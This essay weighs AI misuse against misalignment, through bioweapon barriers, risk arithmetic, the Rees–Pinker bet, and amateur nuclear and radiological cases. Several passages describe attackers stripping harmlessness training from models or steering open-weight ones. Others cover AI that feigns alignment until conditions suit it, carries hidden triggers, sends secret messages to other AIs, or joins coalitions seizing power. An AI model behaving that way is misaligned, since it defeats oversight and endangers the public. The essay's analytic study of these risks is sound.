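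Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives safety assessors a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and they argue that language models can put into words what makes such a project succeed. The example shows that a determined person can sometimes teach himself difficult practical work, but not how often, since people who try and give up are seldom studied. Chemicals are also more predictable than living organisms, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty of making biological weapons to the unpredictability of organisms.

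Ten years before the first popular chatbot, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had already argued in the 2012 article *Barriers to bioweapons* that having the relevant information did not guarantee success. This argument therefore did not begin as a retreat by AI sceptics, though Amodei's complaint that they keep retreating may be fair to some of them. He says they claimed in 2023 that everything an AI system could tell an attacker was already on Google, and when that became hard to maintain, they said the models supplied only theory.

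A better objection is that her evidence comes mostly from states. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book with her response, lists rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and faked results among the things that slowed the Soviet programme. A small group would not face all of these problems, though it would have others. She also counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded, and she leaves out a religious commune's deliberate food poisoning in Oregon in 1984 as too crude and local. Her case is therefore about mass death, and is less reassuring about attacks with a few hundred victims.

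She does not think the barriers are permanent. When one reviewer suggested letting hostile groups waste their money on weapons they could never make, she rejected the idea, writing that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". In the podcast she also declined to say that AI would never help anyone make such a weapon. The interviewer asked about an AI assistant that could check whether a beginner's samples were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgement and thought a skilled human would always have to be involved somewhere. She said this around the start of 2024, and researchers have since begun to test AI assistance on beginners in real laboratories.

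### Why violent people choose familiar weapons

Someone able to build such a weapon would also have to prefer it to simpler ones. Mass killers and terrorists have overwhelmingly used guns, knives, vehicles and ordinary explosives, and their aims help explain why. Someone who wants revenge usually has particular victims in mind. A contagious disease could infect a political movement's supporters as easily as its enemies. Someone who wants to be remembered needs people to know who was responsible, but tracing the origin of an outbreak can take years and may never succeed.

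Armies have had their own reasons not to use disease as a weapon. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, no deliberate use of disease has ever had a major impact on a conflict. In her response to the reviews, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concedes that tested, low-tech methods may give terrorists so much more for their effort that they should not even bother with biology.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that disturbed people may lack the wish or the patience to use AI to build such weapons. This objection concerns the people his argument depends on, because AI would help unskilled attackers most.

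Some invented numbers show how much this could reduce the danger. If there are always 80 willing and able people, each with a 1 per cent chance of success a year, at least one success within thirty years is almost certain. If only one in ten of them would choose a slow and indiscriminate weapon over a familiar one, and impatience makes each of the remaining eight ten times less likely to succeed, the thirty-year probability drops to about 21 per cent, which few people would call safe.

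Past choices are an uncertain guide to intent, because people choose among the things they can do. A man who buys a rifle today may prefer rifles, or he may have nothing deadlier within reach. AI changes nothing if he prefers rifles, but if he was settling for one, his choice is weak evidence of what he would do with a capable assistant. Impatience is similarly ambiguous, since someone who would give up after six months might finish a job that took three weeks. The argument from motive therefore depends partly on the argument from practical difficulty, and AI could weaken both together.

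Besides his general point that motives change, Amodei replies that someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible will be drawn to biology because of how many it could kill. He adds that attackers have already used language models, though not for biology, and that advances in biology may one day allow attacks on selected groups, which would remove one of the main reasons hate-driven attackers have avoided disease. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which is sceptical about the present danger, suggests that large economic upheavals could also increase the number of angry people interested in such weapons.

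These are reasons to expect exceptions, but they don't show that exceptions will be common. Sceptics can fairly answer that people who wanted to kill as many as possible have long existed and have nearly always used less destructive methods.

### Stopping the weapon instead of the answer

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and under the control of ordinary institutions. They expect people to misuse AI, but they think much of the debate looks for safety in the wrong place. They want the main defences downstream of the AI model, at the points where somebody would have to turn its output into harm.

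Their standard example is fraud. Nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal passwords. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest businesses. The email provider is much better placed to catch fraud, because it can check where a message came from and where its links lead. They also oppose making society's safety depend on keeping capable models in a few hands, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and everyone is exposed if the restrictions fail. They would rather make society resilient, partly by giving defenders good AI.

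For weapons, this means watching suppliers, laboratories and borders, and preparing hospitals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical cases lead her to much the same policy. Export controls force a secret programme to buy from whoever will sell, and the mismatched equipment creates new technical problems that its staff may be unable to solve. Inspections can disrupt a programme even when they find nothing. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the prospect of a visit from inspectors or the police led people to stop work, move equipment or destroy part of what they had made. She favours inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, and opposes regulating each new technology based on worst-case scenarios. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, likewise complain that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional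 weapons.

Downstream defences have an advantage over safeguards on models because they work equally well whether an attacker uses an open-weight model, tricks a commercial one or uses no AI at all. They also fit the argument about practical obstacles, because a project that needs many physical steps over a long time gives the authorities many chances to notice it.

But downstream defences help only if they are in place. Amodei supports compulsory screening by companies that make genetic material to order, and notes that American federal law did not require it when he wrote. He cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that screening should have caught. He thinks screening would complement the safeguards on AI models but could not replace them. Inspectors may also see nothing that looks wrong because, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says,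 almost everything in a biological weapons programme has a legitimate scientific or medical use.

The fraud example also makes the approach look better than it is. Email filters work well because they have had billions of messages to learn from, and an occasional miss only costs somebody some money. For a contagious weapon, there might be no earlier attempts from which to improve the defence before the one that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more convincing about frequent crimes that each do little harm than about a weapon that has to succeed only once, which is the case that concerns people worried about catastrophic misuse.

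### What eighty quiet years can rule out

No private person or small group has killed a million people with any weapon since 1945. Sceptics take this as a sign that the danger is small, and a short calculation shows how strongly this record supports that conclusion.

If the probability of such an event is q in every year, and the years are independent, the probability of n years in a row without one is (1 − q)^n. Statisticians often take the value of q that makes this 5 per cent as an upper bound, because with any higher value, n quiet years would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For small q, (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−nq), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

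After 80 years without a successful attack, the 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly risk of one is about 3/80, or 3.75 per cent. That limit is weak reassurance, because a yearly risk of 3.75 per cent adds up to a 68 per cent chance of at least one successful attack in thirty years. If eighty willing people each had a one in ten thousand chance of success each year, the risk would be about 0.8 per cent a year, and it would take about 375 years without a success to rule that out.

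The figure is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far below it. One would also expect eighty years without a catastrophe if the risk were one in a million. But a sceptic who wants to show that the risk is that small needs other evidence, such as the history of weapons programmes.

The record is also weaker evidence of difficulty if few people have tried. If ten serious attempts took place in those 80 years and all failed, each could still, by the same method, have had a 26 per cent chance of success. Sceptics attribute the absence of successful attacks to both rare intent and practical obstacles, but the more of it they attribute to rare intent, the less they can infer from it about the obstacles.

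Nearly all of those years also came before capable AI, so the bound is a poor guide to the future if q has changed. The first popular chatbot, ChatGPT, appeared in November 2022, and four quiet years since then would rule out only a yearly risk above about 53 per cent (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few years). If the relevant date is instead mid-2025, when Anthropic added stronger protections against biological misuse because of its test results, there has been little more than one quiet year, which rules out only a yearly risk above about 95 per cent.

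Sceptics can reasonably reply that similar claims have been made before. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s, people have said that one new technology after another would put biological weapons within reach of the untrained, including synthetic biology, made-to-order DNA and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biological attacks have stayed rare through all of those supposed turning points, which is at least some evidence against people who are quick to announce them. It is weaker evidence against the claim about AI, because none of the earlier tools could answer a beginner's questions.

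### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Two well-known scientists bet money on this disagreement. The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, made his prediction in 2002. Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes the passage in his book where he staked a thousand dollars that an instance of "bioerror or bioterror" would kill a million people by 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for 400 dollars. By then, according to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, the bet required a single case of bioterror or bioerror to cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020.

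Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both Rees and Pinker, quotes Rees's explanation. Rees was worried about terrorist groups, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, and he thought regulations would be about as hard to enforce as the drug laws. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker gave his reasons in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), suggesting that bioterrorism might be a phantom menace because living organisms make poor weapons and terrorists are more interested in theatre than in damage.

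Covid-19 then killed well over a million people in 2020. Pinker had won the bet if the virus came from an animal, but Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory, since that would make it a bioerror. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, asked whether it was time to decide. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, recalls that neither of them had foreseen such an ambiguous cause, and that both found the early consensus for an animal origin too weak to settle the bet.

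In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved its question on this, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, as "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

Hardly anyone thinks this answers the scientific question. Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory, had predicted the result because he thought most of the agencies would never take a position. Rees told him that the odds had moved towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker expected to win but put the probability of a laboratory origin at 0.6. The World Health Organization's advisory group reported in June 2025. In the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, most of its members explain why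 they concluded that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

The dispute between Rees and Pinker was only about a possible accident. No "weirdo" or terrorist group had caused anywhere near a million casualties by the end of 2020, so the part of Rees's prediction about deliberate attacks failed, whatever the origin of the virus. If he was right about how many people would be able to carry out such an attack, they were remarkably unwilling to do so, as both Amodei and the sceptics would expect of trained scientists. If the virus leaked from a laboratory, the 80-year record of biological disasters caused by humans would contain one event of this size instead of none, and the upper bound on the yearly probability of such an event would rise from 3.75 to about 5.9 per cent.

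## Whether an obedient AI is as dangerous as a misaligned one

Rees and Pinker's bet was about what people would do out of malice or carelessness. Many researchers think people are the smaller problem, because an AI more capable than its makers could do as much harm for its own ends as a terrorist could with its help. They hope to prevent this through alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, but an aligned AI could still obey someone who wants a plague.

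### The doomsday cultist's request

Michael Nielsen's essay *ASI existential risk*, the text of an April 2025 talk, uses "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to mean AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist, like those in Aum Shinrikyo, asking an ASI to design an exceptionally dangerous virus and help release it. He then works through a sceptic's possible replies.

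Nielsen grants that companies have had some success in training AI to refuse dangerous requests, but he doesn't expect it to last. Somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armies, open-source groups and people who prize knowledge for its own sake will not all make the same choice as a company selling a chatbot. He also thinks that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a simple goal, and that experiments can test progress towards it, while a policy on what to refuse is complicated, partly a matter of opinion, and always open to renegotiation. He concludes that unrestricted systems will be far easier to build than restricted ones, and so will spread.

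He also doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence that knows only harmless things. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Unaided scientists might take centuries to find a "recipe for ruin", or never find one. A superintelligence could find one quickly, and the recipe would then be dangerous whoever had it.

He emphatically denies that he worries only about misuse and not about rogue AI, as people often assume. He thinks a rogue AI and a cultist with an obedient one could cause the same disaster, so people who find rogue AI far-fetched are wrong to dismiss the disaster too. He also criticizes those who take rogue AI seriously and go into alignment research. He thinks their work reduces some risks but also makes AI easier to sell, which brings dangerous capabilities sooner. Companies will pay for that kind of safety,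 but far fewer people will pay for work that stops dangerous technologies from spreading.

He thinks the best reply to his story is that institutions, with superintelligent help, would stop the cultist by other means, such as controls on laboratory equipment and ordinary police work. He expects this to work in the short term, as it has with most inventions, but to fail if capabilities jump faster than institutions can adapt.

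Nielsen gives good reasons to doubt that aligned AI would automatically be safe, but he is less convincing when he treats control as a side issue. People who could reliably control a superintelligence could order it to leave certain technologies alone, or to develop a defence before revealing a danger. The cultist Nielsen describes also needs an AI to do what he asks, not just to contain dangerous information, and getting an AI to do what people ask is a large part of alignment.

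### Techniques that could help the wrong person

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base their argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this dependence. They define AGI as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They see a serious risk that a misaligned AGI will try to disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI gives power to the people who direct it instead. People who want to use AGI to conquer a country or kill its population need it to carry out their plans reliably, so progress in alignment seems to make such plans more feasible.

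The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023) that AGI that always tries to do what its operators want would give them enormous power, which somebody would almost certainly exploit catastrophically in time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree about the danger but deny that it follows from the meaning of "aligned". An AI is always aligned with some group of people or other beings. If that group is a dictator and his friends, the AI gives everybody else's interests no weight, but if it includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody's interests are left out. This last kind of alignment avoids the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse in principle. To find out whether alignment makes misuse more likely in practice, they look at the techniques that researchers use.

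The most common alignment methods train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the original model. In a variation called constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback. Developers generally use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

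Training a model to be harmless works against misuse, but training it to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to an attacker. A model that ignored instructions or invented its answers would be of little use to him even if nobody had trained it to refuse. If he defeats the harmlessness training, he gets a capable and truthful assistant that somebody else paid to produce. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

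In another technique, representation engineering, researchers identify the activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then adjust it to make the model more or less honest. Because this requires access to the model's internals, generally only the developer can use it on a closed model, but anyone with the skill and hardware could use it on an open-weight model.

The two philosophers also worry about corrigibility, which lets people correct an AI's goals. Safety researchers want it because the first attempt to specify those goals will probably contain mistakes. But a system that accepts new goals from its makers will also accept them from whoever takes the makers' place, including a government that seizes the company.

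Corrigibility is one way to achieve what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals adjust as people's goals change. Under static alignment, the goals match now but may not match later. A statically aligned AI is harder to misuse because it may stop cooperating partway through a long plan, but it can become misaligned for the same reason. Autonomy involves a similar tradeoff. A highly autonomous AGI whose goals included resisting misuse would probably succeed, but autonomy makes an AI more dangerous if its goals are wrong.

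Some work may reduce the danger of either misalignment or misuse without adding much to the other. Robustness research, for example, tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs. A robust model that refuses to help with weapons keeps refusing, and the research gives nobody a new way to steer it. Giving AI systems goals with a natural end also seems promising, since a person who wants to have fun tonight has less use for unlimited power than one who wants to maximise pleasure for ever. Governments could reduce both dangers by slowing races between developers, requiring independent risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. Aligning an AI with everyone's interests would help less in practice than in principle, because anyone with enough access can retrain it to serve other goals.

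The two authors call their conclusion speculative and do not want to abandon alignment. How much danger alignment adds depends on what an aligned model is compared with. A language model without any feedback training is hardly any use to terrorists or customers, so companies are unlikely to offer one. In practice they choose between more and less careful training, and careful training includes refusals. Ordinary customers of a commercial service therefore get helpfulness and harmlessness together. The tradeoff is most worrying where somebody can keep the helpfulness and remove the harmlessness, as a developer, a thief or the user of an open-weight model might.

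*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, offers some evidence that people already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. It supports continued alignment research and proposes, among other remedies, having many competing models. Competition would make it harder for one government or company to control what people read, but it would also give someone seeking a weapon more models to ask for help.

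### Why many people put misalignment first

*Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, a short explainer on the forum LessWrong, accepts that misuse is a real danger. It compares AI to fire, which people can use to cook food or burn down a village, but which can also spread and burn down a city when someone lights it with good intentions. Nobody knows how to specify safe goals for a highly advanced AI and get it to follow them, so even well-meaning users could cause a catastrophe.

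On this view, alignment logically comes first, because no one, whether a terrorist, a hospital or a president, can direct a system that nobody can align. If alignment fails badly enough, a catastrophe follows no matter who has an account, and keeping malicious people out will have made no difference. Misuse remains a problem if alignment succeeds, but people will then have capable, obedient AI to help them deal with it.

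Some people add that misuse is easier to deal with than misalignment. *Alignment is not all you need* describes their view that society can tackle most misuse with existing methods, such as those that stop bioterrorists today. Researchers have worked on misalignment for years and still aren't sure how to solve it. The essay's title suggests, however, that this argument doesn't settle the matter.

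Another reason to put misalignment first is that it gets too little attention. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, says that policymakers increasingly recognise misuse and have begun to address it, but are less aware of misalignment. It adds that researchers cannot fully explain the worrying behaviour they find in tests or confidently prevent it. If this is right, an extra hour of a minister's time may do more good on misalignment than on misuse, even if the two dangers are equally large.

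The argument from logic works only if alignment is all or nothing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that it comes in degrees, and that the worst combination is an AI obedient enough to help with a single catastrophic act but not obedient enough to be safe. Today's chatbots follow most instructions most of the time, although nobody claims to have solved alignment for much more capable systems. A misaligned AI that nobody can direct is an extreme case, and in less extreme cases the dangers of misuse and misalignment exist together.

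AI might still be dangerous even if alignment is solved. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues that researchers can build AI that follows the words and intent of instructions and reports truthfully on what it does, but that this does not guarantee a good outcome. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more pessimistic. It predicts that solving alignment would probably lead to AGI that follows human orders, and that more and more people would acquire such systems unless somebody prevented it. Each owner would then have a reason to attack before the others did, since the first to attack would probably win.

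The formula for lone attackers also applies here. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in control of such an AGI has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of using it catastrophically. The probability of at least one catastrophe in thirty years is then about 14 per cent if five people are in control, and about 95 per cent if a hundred are. Even people who do not want mass death could use the AGI this way because they fear the others.

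### Adding the two risks together

Let m be the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, and let u be the chance of a catastrophe from misuse if humanity avoids the first kind. The total risk is then:

m + (1 − m)u

The second term contains 1 − m because, on this way of counting, misuse matters only if misalignment has not already caused a catastrophe.

Two people who agree that u is 20 per cent would still give terrorists very different amounts of attention if they disagreed enough about m. Suppose one is pessimistic about alignment and puts m at 50 per cent. Her total is 60 per cent, and misuse adds only 10 points to it. If the other is optimistic and puts m at 5 per cent, his total is 24 per cent, and misuse contributes 19 points, or nearly four fifths.

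The formula also gives the effect of a small reduction in either risk. Reducing m by one percentage point lowers the total by 1 − u points, which is 0.8 points for both the pessimist and the optimist. Reducing u by one point lowers it by 1 − m points, which is 0.5 for the pessimist and 0.95 for the optimist. Reducing the larger risk by a point always lowers the total more, though it may also be harder to do.

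The pessimist and the optimist should also differ in how much they worry about alignment techniques that help attackers. Suppose a new technique would halve m but make misuse more likely. For the pessimist, m would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the technique would be worth using unless it raised u from 20 to above about 47 per cent. For the optimist, m would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and a rise in u from 20 to just over 22 per cent would cancel the benefit. The tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe is therefore a serious problem mainly for people who already expect alignment to go fairly well.

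This calculation treats all catastrophes as equally bad, though few people think they are. It gives an AI takeover that ended humanity the same weight as an attack that killed a million people. Anyone who cares mainly about extinction should use a lower u, perhaps much lower, which would bring them closer to putting misalignment first.

### Which danger would come first

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* objects that dangerous misuse should arrive well before dangerous misalignment. On this account, misalignment becomes serious only when an AI's work is too difficult for people to check thoroughly. The image generator Stable Diffusion can't form a plot and hide it in its pictures, but people can already use it to do harm. The author expects systems well short of AGI to be capable of meaningful harm in the wrong hands, but concedes that the case for putting misalignment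 first would be stronger if AGI suddenly appeared, ready to use.

If the two risks are independent, their order does not change the total. With a 20 per cent chance of a misuse catastrophe first and a 50 per cent chance of a misalignment catastrophe afterwards, the total is 60 per cent. Misuse accounts for 20 of those points, compared with 10 if misalignment came first. Work to prevent misuse is also valuable even if alignment later fails, because it may have prevented an earlier disaster. The claim that preventing misuse is pointless without alignment therefore depends on misalignment coming first.

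The timing is less certain than this objection assumes. A system too weak to outwit its developers might also be too weak to get an unskilled person through a difficult weapons project, in which case early misuse would mostly mean fraud, hacking and other crimes well short of catastrophe. AI agents also did damage in 2026 that nobody had asked them to do, so misaligned behaviour is not limited to a future AGI. An early attack could also change what came later, by frightening governments into slowing AI development or by weakening the institutions that would have to oversee it.

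### Doubts about the distinction

All these arguments assume that one can tell misuse and misalignment apart. Katja Grace of AI Impacts writes in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) that the categories become less helpful when one thinks through specific scenarios. She imagines a businessman, Bob, deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans company strategy and will make his business thrive. He suspects that if everybody buys one, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, and their only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a disaster.

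The AI systems eventually take over and the future reflects their strange values, which looks like misalignment. But people like Bob knowingly caused this by their choices, which looks like misuse. Legislators who left the decision to Bob may also have made a mistake, which looks like an accident. Grace thinks this is "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy", and that it makes little sense to ask whose values caused it, because the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the AI's.

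Her example shows that the categories overlap for slow disasters with millions of contributors. It is much weaker evidence of overlap when a man asks for a weapon because he wants people dead. Bob resembles a reckless actor more than a malicious one, and even that comparison is loose because his own contribution to the danger is tiny.

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo goes further and proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that people used to misuse AI as they would a tool, but will increasingly do so by telling an agent to act on its own. From then on, an agent acting for a terrorist would look much the same as one acting for itself.

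He therefore thinks the technical work overlaps. Developers need much the same monitoring tools to catch misbehaving AI as to catch malicious users. An AI that pretends to be aligned until circumstances suit it poses a similar problem to an AI in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger, because some unknown input will suddenly change how either one behaves. Secret messages that one AI sends to make another misbehave resemble the messages that people write to trick a model into helping them.

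Ngo argues that, for policy, who commits the misuse matters more than whether the case counts as misuse. If the worry is terrorists with biological weapons, publishing powerful models looks dangerous. But military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. States will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so someone who mainly fears states might want open models for defence. Ngo would replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

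Some others share his impatience. One participant in the discussion under *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* says the distinction is rarely useful and that people should say exactly what they are talking about.

Ngo is probably right about monitoring, but when the aim is to stop a private individual, it matters a great deal whether a person or an AI formed the plan. A person has an account, makes purchases and may be afraid of prison. A company can refuse him service and the police can arrest him, but neither measure works against an AI. Ngo's definition of a coalition also fits the lone destroyer badly, because someone who wants everybody dead isn't trying to seize power.

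### Destroyers and would-be rulers

People who misuse AI can also be divided into those who want destruction and those who want power. When Amodei discusses the first group, he assumes that AI systems reliably do what people want. He then writes that we should also worry, "likely substantially more so", about people who misuse AI to seize power.

One of his reasons resembles the argument about accomplices. Today's dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel those people will be. Obedient AI would have no such limits. He also fears that a country whose military controlled the most powerful AI could dominate countries without anything comparable, which could lead to a worldwide dictatorship. Unlike a lone attacker, who needs AI mainly for abilities he lacks, a ruler already has most of the means and needs AI to replace the people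 who might disobey.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that these two kinds of misuse need different remedies. Training a model to refuse, or leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data, can stop a customer who wants a weapon. These measures do little to stop the head of an AI company, or a government that takes the company over, because they can change the model or use a version that never refuses. He would rely instead on openness about what companies are doing, which makes a small conspiracy harder to keep secret, and on computer security that guards against insiders as well as outside thieves. He complains that people justify work on misuse by pointing to terrorists, then speak as if the same work dealt with tyrants.

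The remedies can conflict. If an AI puts its developer's rules above its users' wishes, the public is safer from a lone attacker, but the developer gains power. An AI that obeys every user gives the developer less power over what people do with it, but it also helps the attacker. Refusals may still offer some protection against powerful people. A company head whose ordinary models refused to help with a coup would need access to an unrestricted one, and colleagues could control or at least notice that access. Refusals could not stop a government with full authority over the system.

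## Attempts to build nuclear and radiological devices at home

A few people tried to build nuclear or radiological devices at home long before AI systems could help anyone with physics. Their cases give some idea of who attempts this out of curiosity or a grievance, and of what stops them.

David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, and Richard Handl, an unemployed man in Sweden, each wanted to build a nuclear reactor, not a weapon. James Cummings in Maine and Glendon Scott Crawford in New York apparently wanted to hurt people with radiation, but neither was trying to make a nuclear bomb.

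Radioactive material gives off radiation as its atoms decay, and small amounts of it have many everyday uses. Fissile material is much rarer and can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out, as an outbreak does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. A reactor holds the average at one, and a bomb pushes it well above one for an instant. Someone can therefore collect a dangerous amount of radioactive material without being any closer to a working reactor or a bomb.

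### David Hahn's potting shed

*The Radioactive Boy Scout* (Silverstein, 1998), an article in Harper's Magazine, tells Hahn's story based on interviews with him, his family and the officials who dealt with him. Hahn grew up near Detroit, and his parents divorced when he was small. When he was ten, his stepmother's father gave him a book of chemistry experiments, and by twelve he was reading his father's college textbooks. His experiments wrecked his bedroom, and later an explosion in the basement knocked him half unconscious. His stepmother banned the experiments, so he moved them to a potting shed at his mother's house.

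In 1991, aged fourteen, Hahn earned a Boy Scout merit badge in atomic energy. He went on to collect radioactive material and experiment with it. His mother and her boyfriend noticed that he sometimes wore a gas mask and worked until two in the morning, but assumed the science was beyond them. His father knew some chemistry, but thought his son was exaggerating to get attention.

Hahn was a poor student outside science and nearly failed the state's tests in mathematics and reading. He filled some of the gaps in his knowledge by writing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, as "Professor Hahn". An official there answered the teenager's technical questions without knowing who he was. People now fear that AI systems will give similarly tailored expert advice to users they can't identify.

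At seventeen, he decided to build a model of a breeder reactor, a type that makes new nuclear fuel as it runs. He knew he had no chance of a sustained chain reaction, but wanted to get as far as he could. Over several weeks, his Geiger counter showed the radiation rising. When it picked up radiation five doors away from his mother's house, he decided he had too much radioactive material in one place and began to take the model apart.

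The authorities found out by chance in the early hours of 31 August 1994, when police answered a call about a young man who seemed to be stealing tyres. They searched Hahn's car and found a locked toolbox, which he warned them was radioactive. Fearing it was an atomic bomb, they towed the car to their headquarters. A bomb squad established that it was not, but the radioactive material in the boot set off a federal emergency plan.

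Hahn said little, and state officials didn't learn about the shed until he agreed to an interview that November. By the time they surveyed it, his mother had thrown away most of the contents because she was afraid of losing her house. The Environmental Protection Agency dismantled the shed in June 1995 for about $60,000 and sent the remains to a waste site in Utah. According to the official assessment, plants and animals in the yard showed no noticeable damage, but a release of radioactive dust could have put 40,000 nearby residents at risk.

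Hahn told his mother's boyfriend that the world would one day run out of oil and that he wanted to do something about it. He told Silverstein that the experiments were an escape from an unhappy adolescence and had won him some respect. Nothing in the story suggests malice, but Hahn had written in his notes that a tiny amount of radioactive material in the body could be fatal. He carried on for years with neighbours on the other side of a fence, which makes him a clear example of a reckless actor.

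In 2007 police arrested Hahn for stealing from his apartment building, and some officials suggested he might have links to Islamic terrorist groups. His father said officers tore up the apartment's walls and found no dangerous levels of radiation. In *Radioactive Hysteria*, Silverstein (2007) wrote that Hahn "never generated nuclear energy" and that he was confident Hahn had not meant to harm anyone. Hahn pleaded guilty to attempted larceny. He died in 2016, at 39, from the combined effects of alcohol and drugs.

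### Richard Handl's kitchen

In 2011 Handl, a 31-year-old who had worked in a factory, began trying to build a reactor in his flat in Ängelholm. He described his progress openly on a blog called "Richard's Reactor". Naharnet's *Swede Tried to Build Kitchen Nuke Reactor 'Just for Fun'*, a news agency report, quotes his aim as "just for fun and to see if it's possible to split atoms at home". He had no use for the electricity a reactor could produce. At one point he caused a small explosion on his stove.

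The Local's *Swede held for building nuclear reactor in his kitchen* (2011) reports that, despite the blog, the authorities noticed him only when he emailed Sweden's radiation safety agency to ask whether the project was legal. Police searched the flat on 20 July 2011, took the radioactive material and briefly detained him. In 2014 a court convicted him of breaking radiation safety and environmental laws and fined him 13,600 kronor, then about 2,000 dollars. He never came close to having a working reactor.

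A malicious person would have avoided the agency, but Handl seems to have assumed that an official would tell him if he was doing something wrong. A reckless person like him might ask an AI system the same question just as openly, and a plain warning could be enough to stop him. Hahn would have been harder to deter because he already knew about the danger and lied to get information.

### James Cummings and Glendon Scott Crawford

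Police came to Cummings's home in Belfast, Maine, on 9 December 2008 after his wife, they said, had shot him dead. Inside, investigators found radioactive material and instructions for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter such material. *Dirty bomb parts found in slain man's home* (Bangor Daily News, 2009) quotes an FBI intelligence report, published by WikiLeaks, that also mentions components for a radiological device. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, calls him a neo-Nazi in *Neo-Nazis With Bomb Parts in Alabama, Maine*.

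Cummings was dead, so no court tried him or established what he planned to do. The instructions, the components and his politics make a violent purpose plausible, but this evidence is circumstantial. He was also far from having a weapon that could have harmed a city. Maine's Department of Public Safety said that the items never put the public at risk (Bangor Daily News, *Officials say dirty bomb materials no threat*, 2009). That assessment covers only what he had in December 2008, not what he might have had a few years later.

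*Some dirty bomb materials easy to get* (Bangor Daily News, 2009) reports that two University of Maine scientists thought private citizens could usually obtain small quantities of such materials, but that anyone who obtained large amounts would very probably attract police attention. This is a reason to doubt that he could have got much further.

Crawford's intentions are far better established because a jury heard the evidence. SPLC's *Klansman Convicted of Trying to Build ‘Radiation Gun’ to Kill Muslims* (2015) describes him as a repairman with a high-school education who had worked at General Electric for twenty years. He was a self-professed member of the Ku Klux Klan and wanted a machine that he could switch on by remote control to expose people to lethal doses of radiation.

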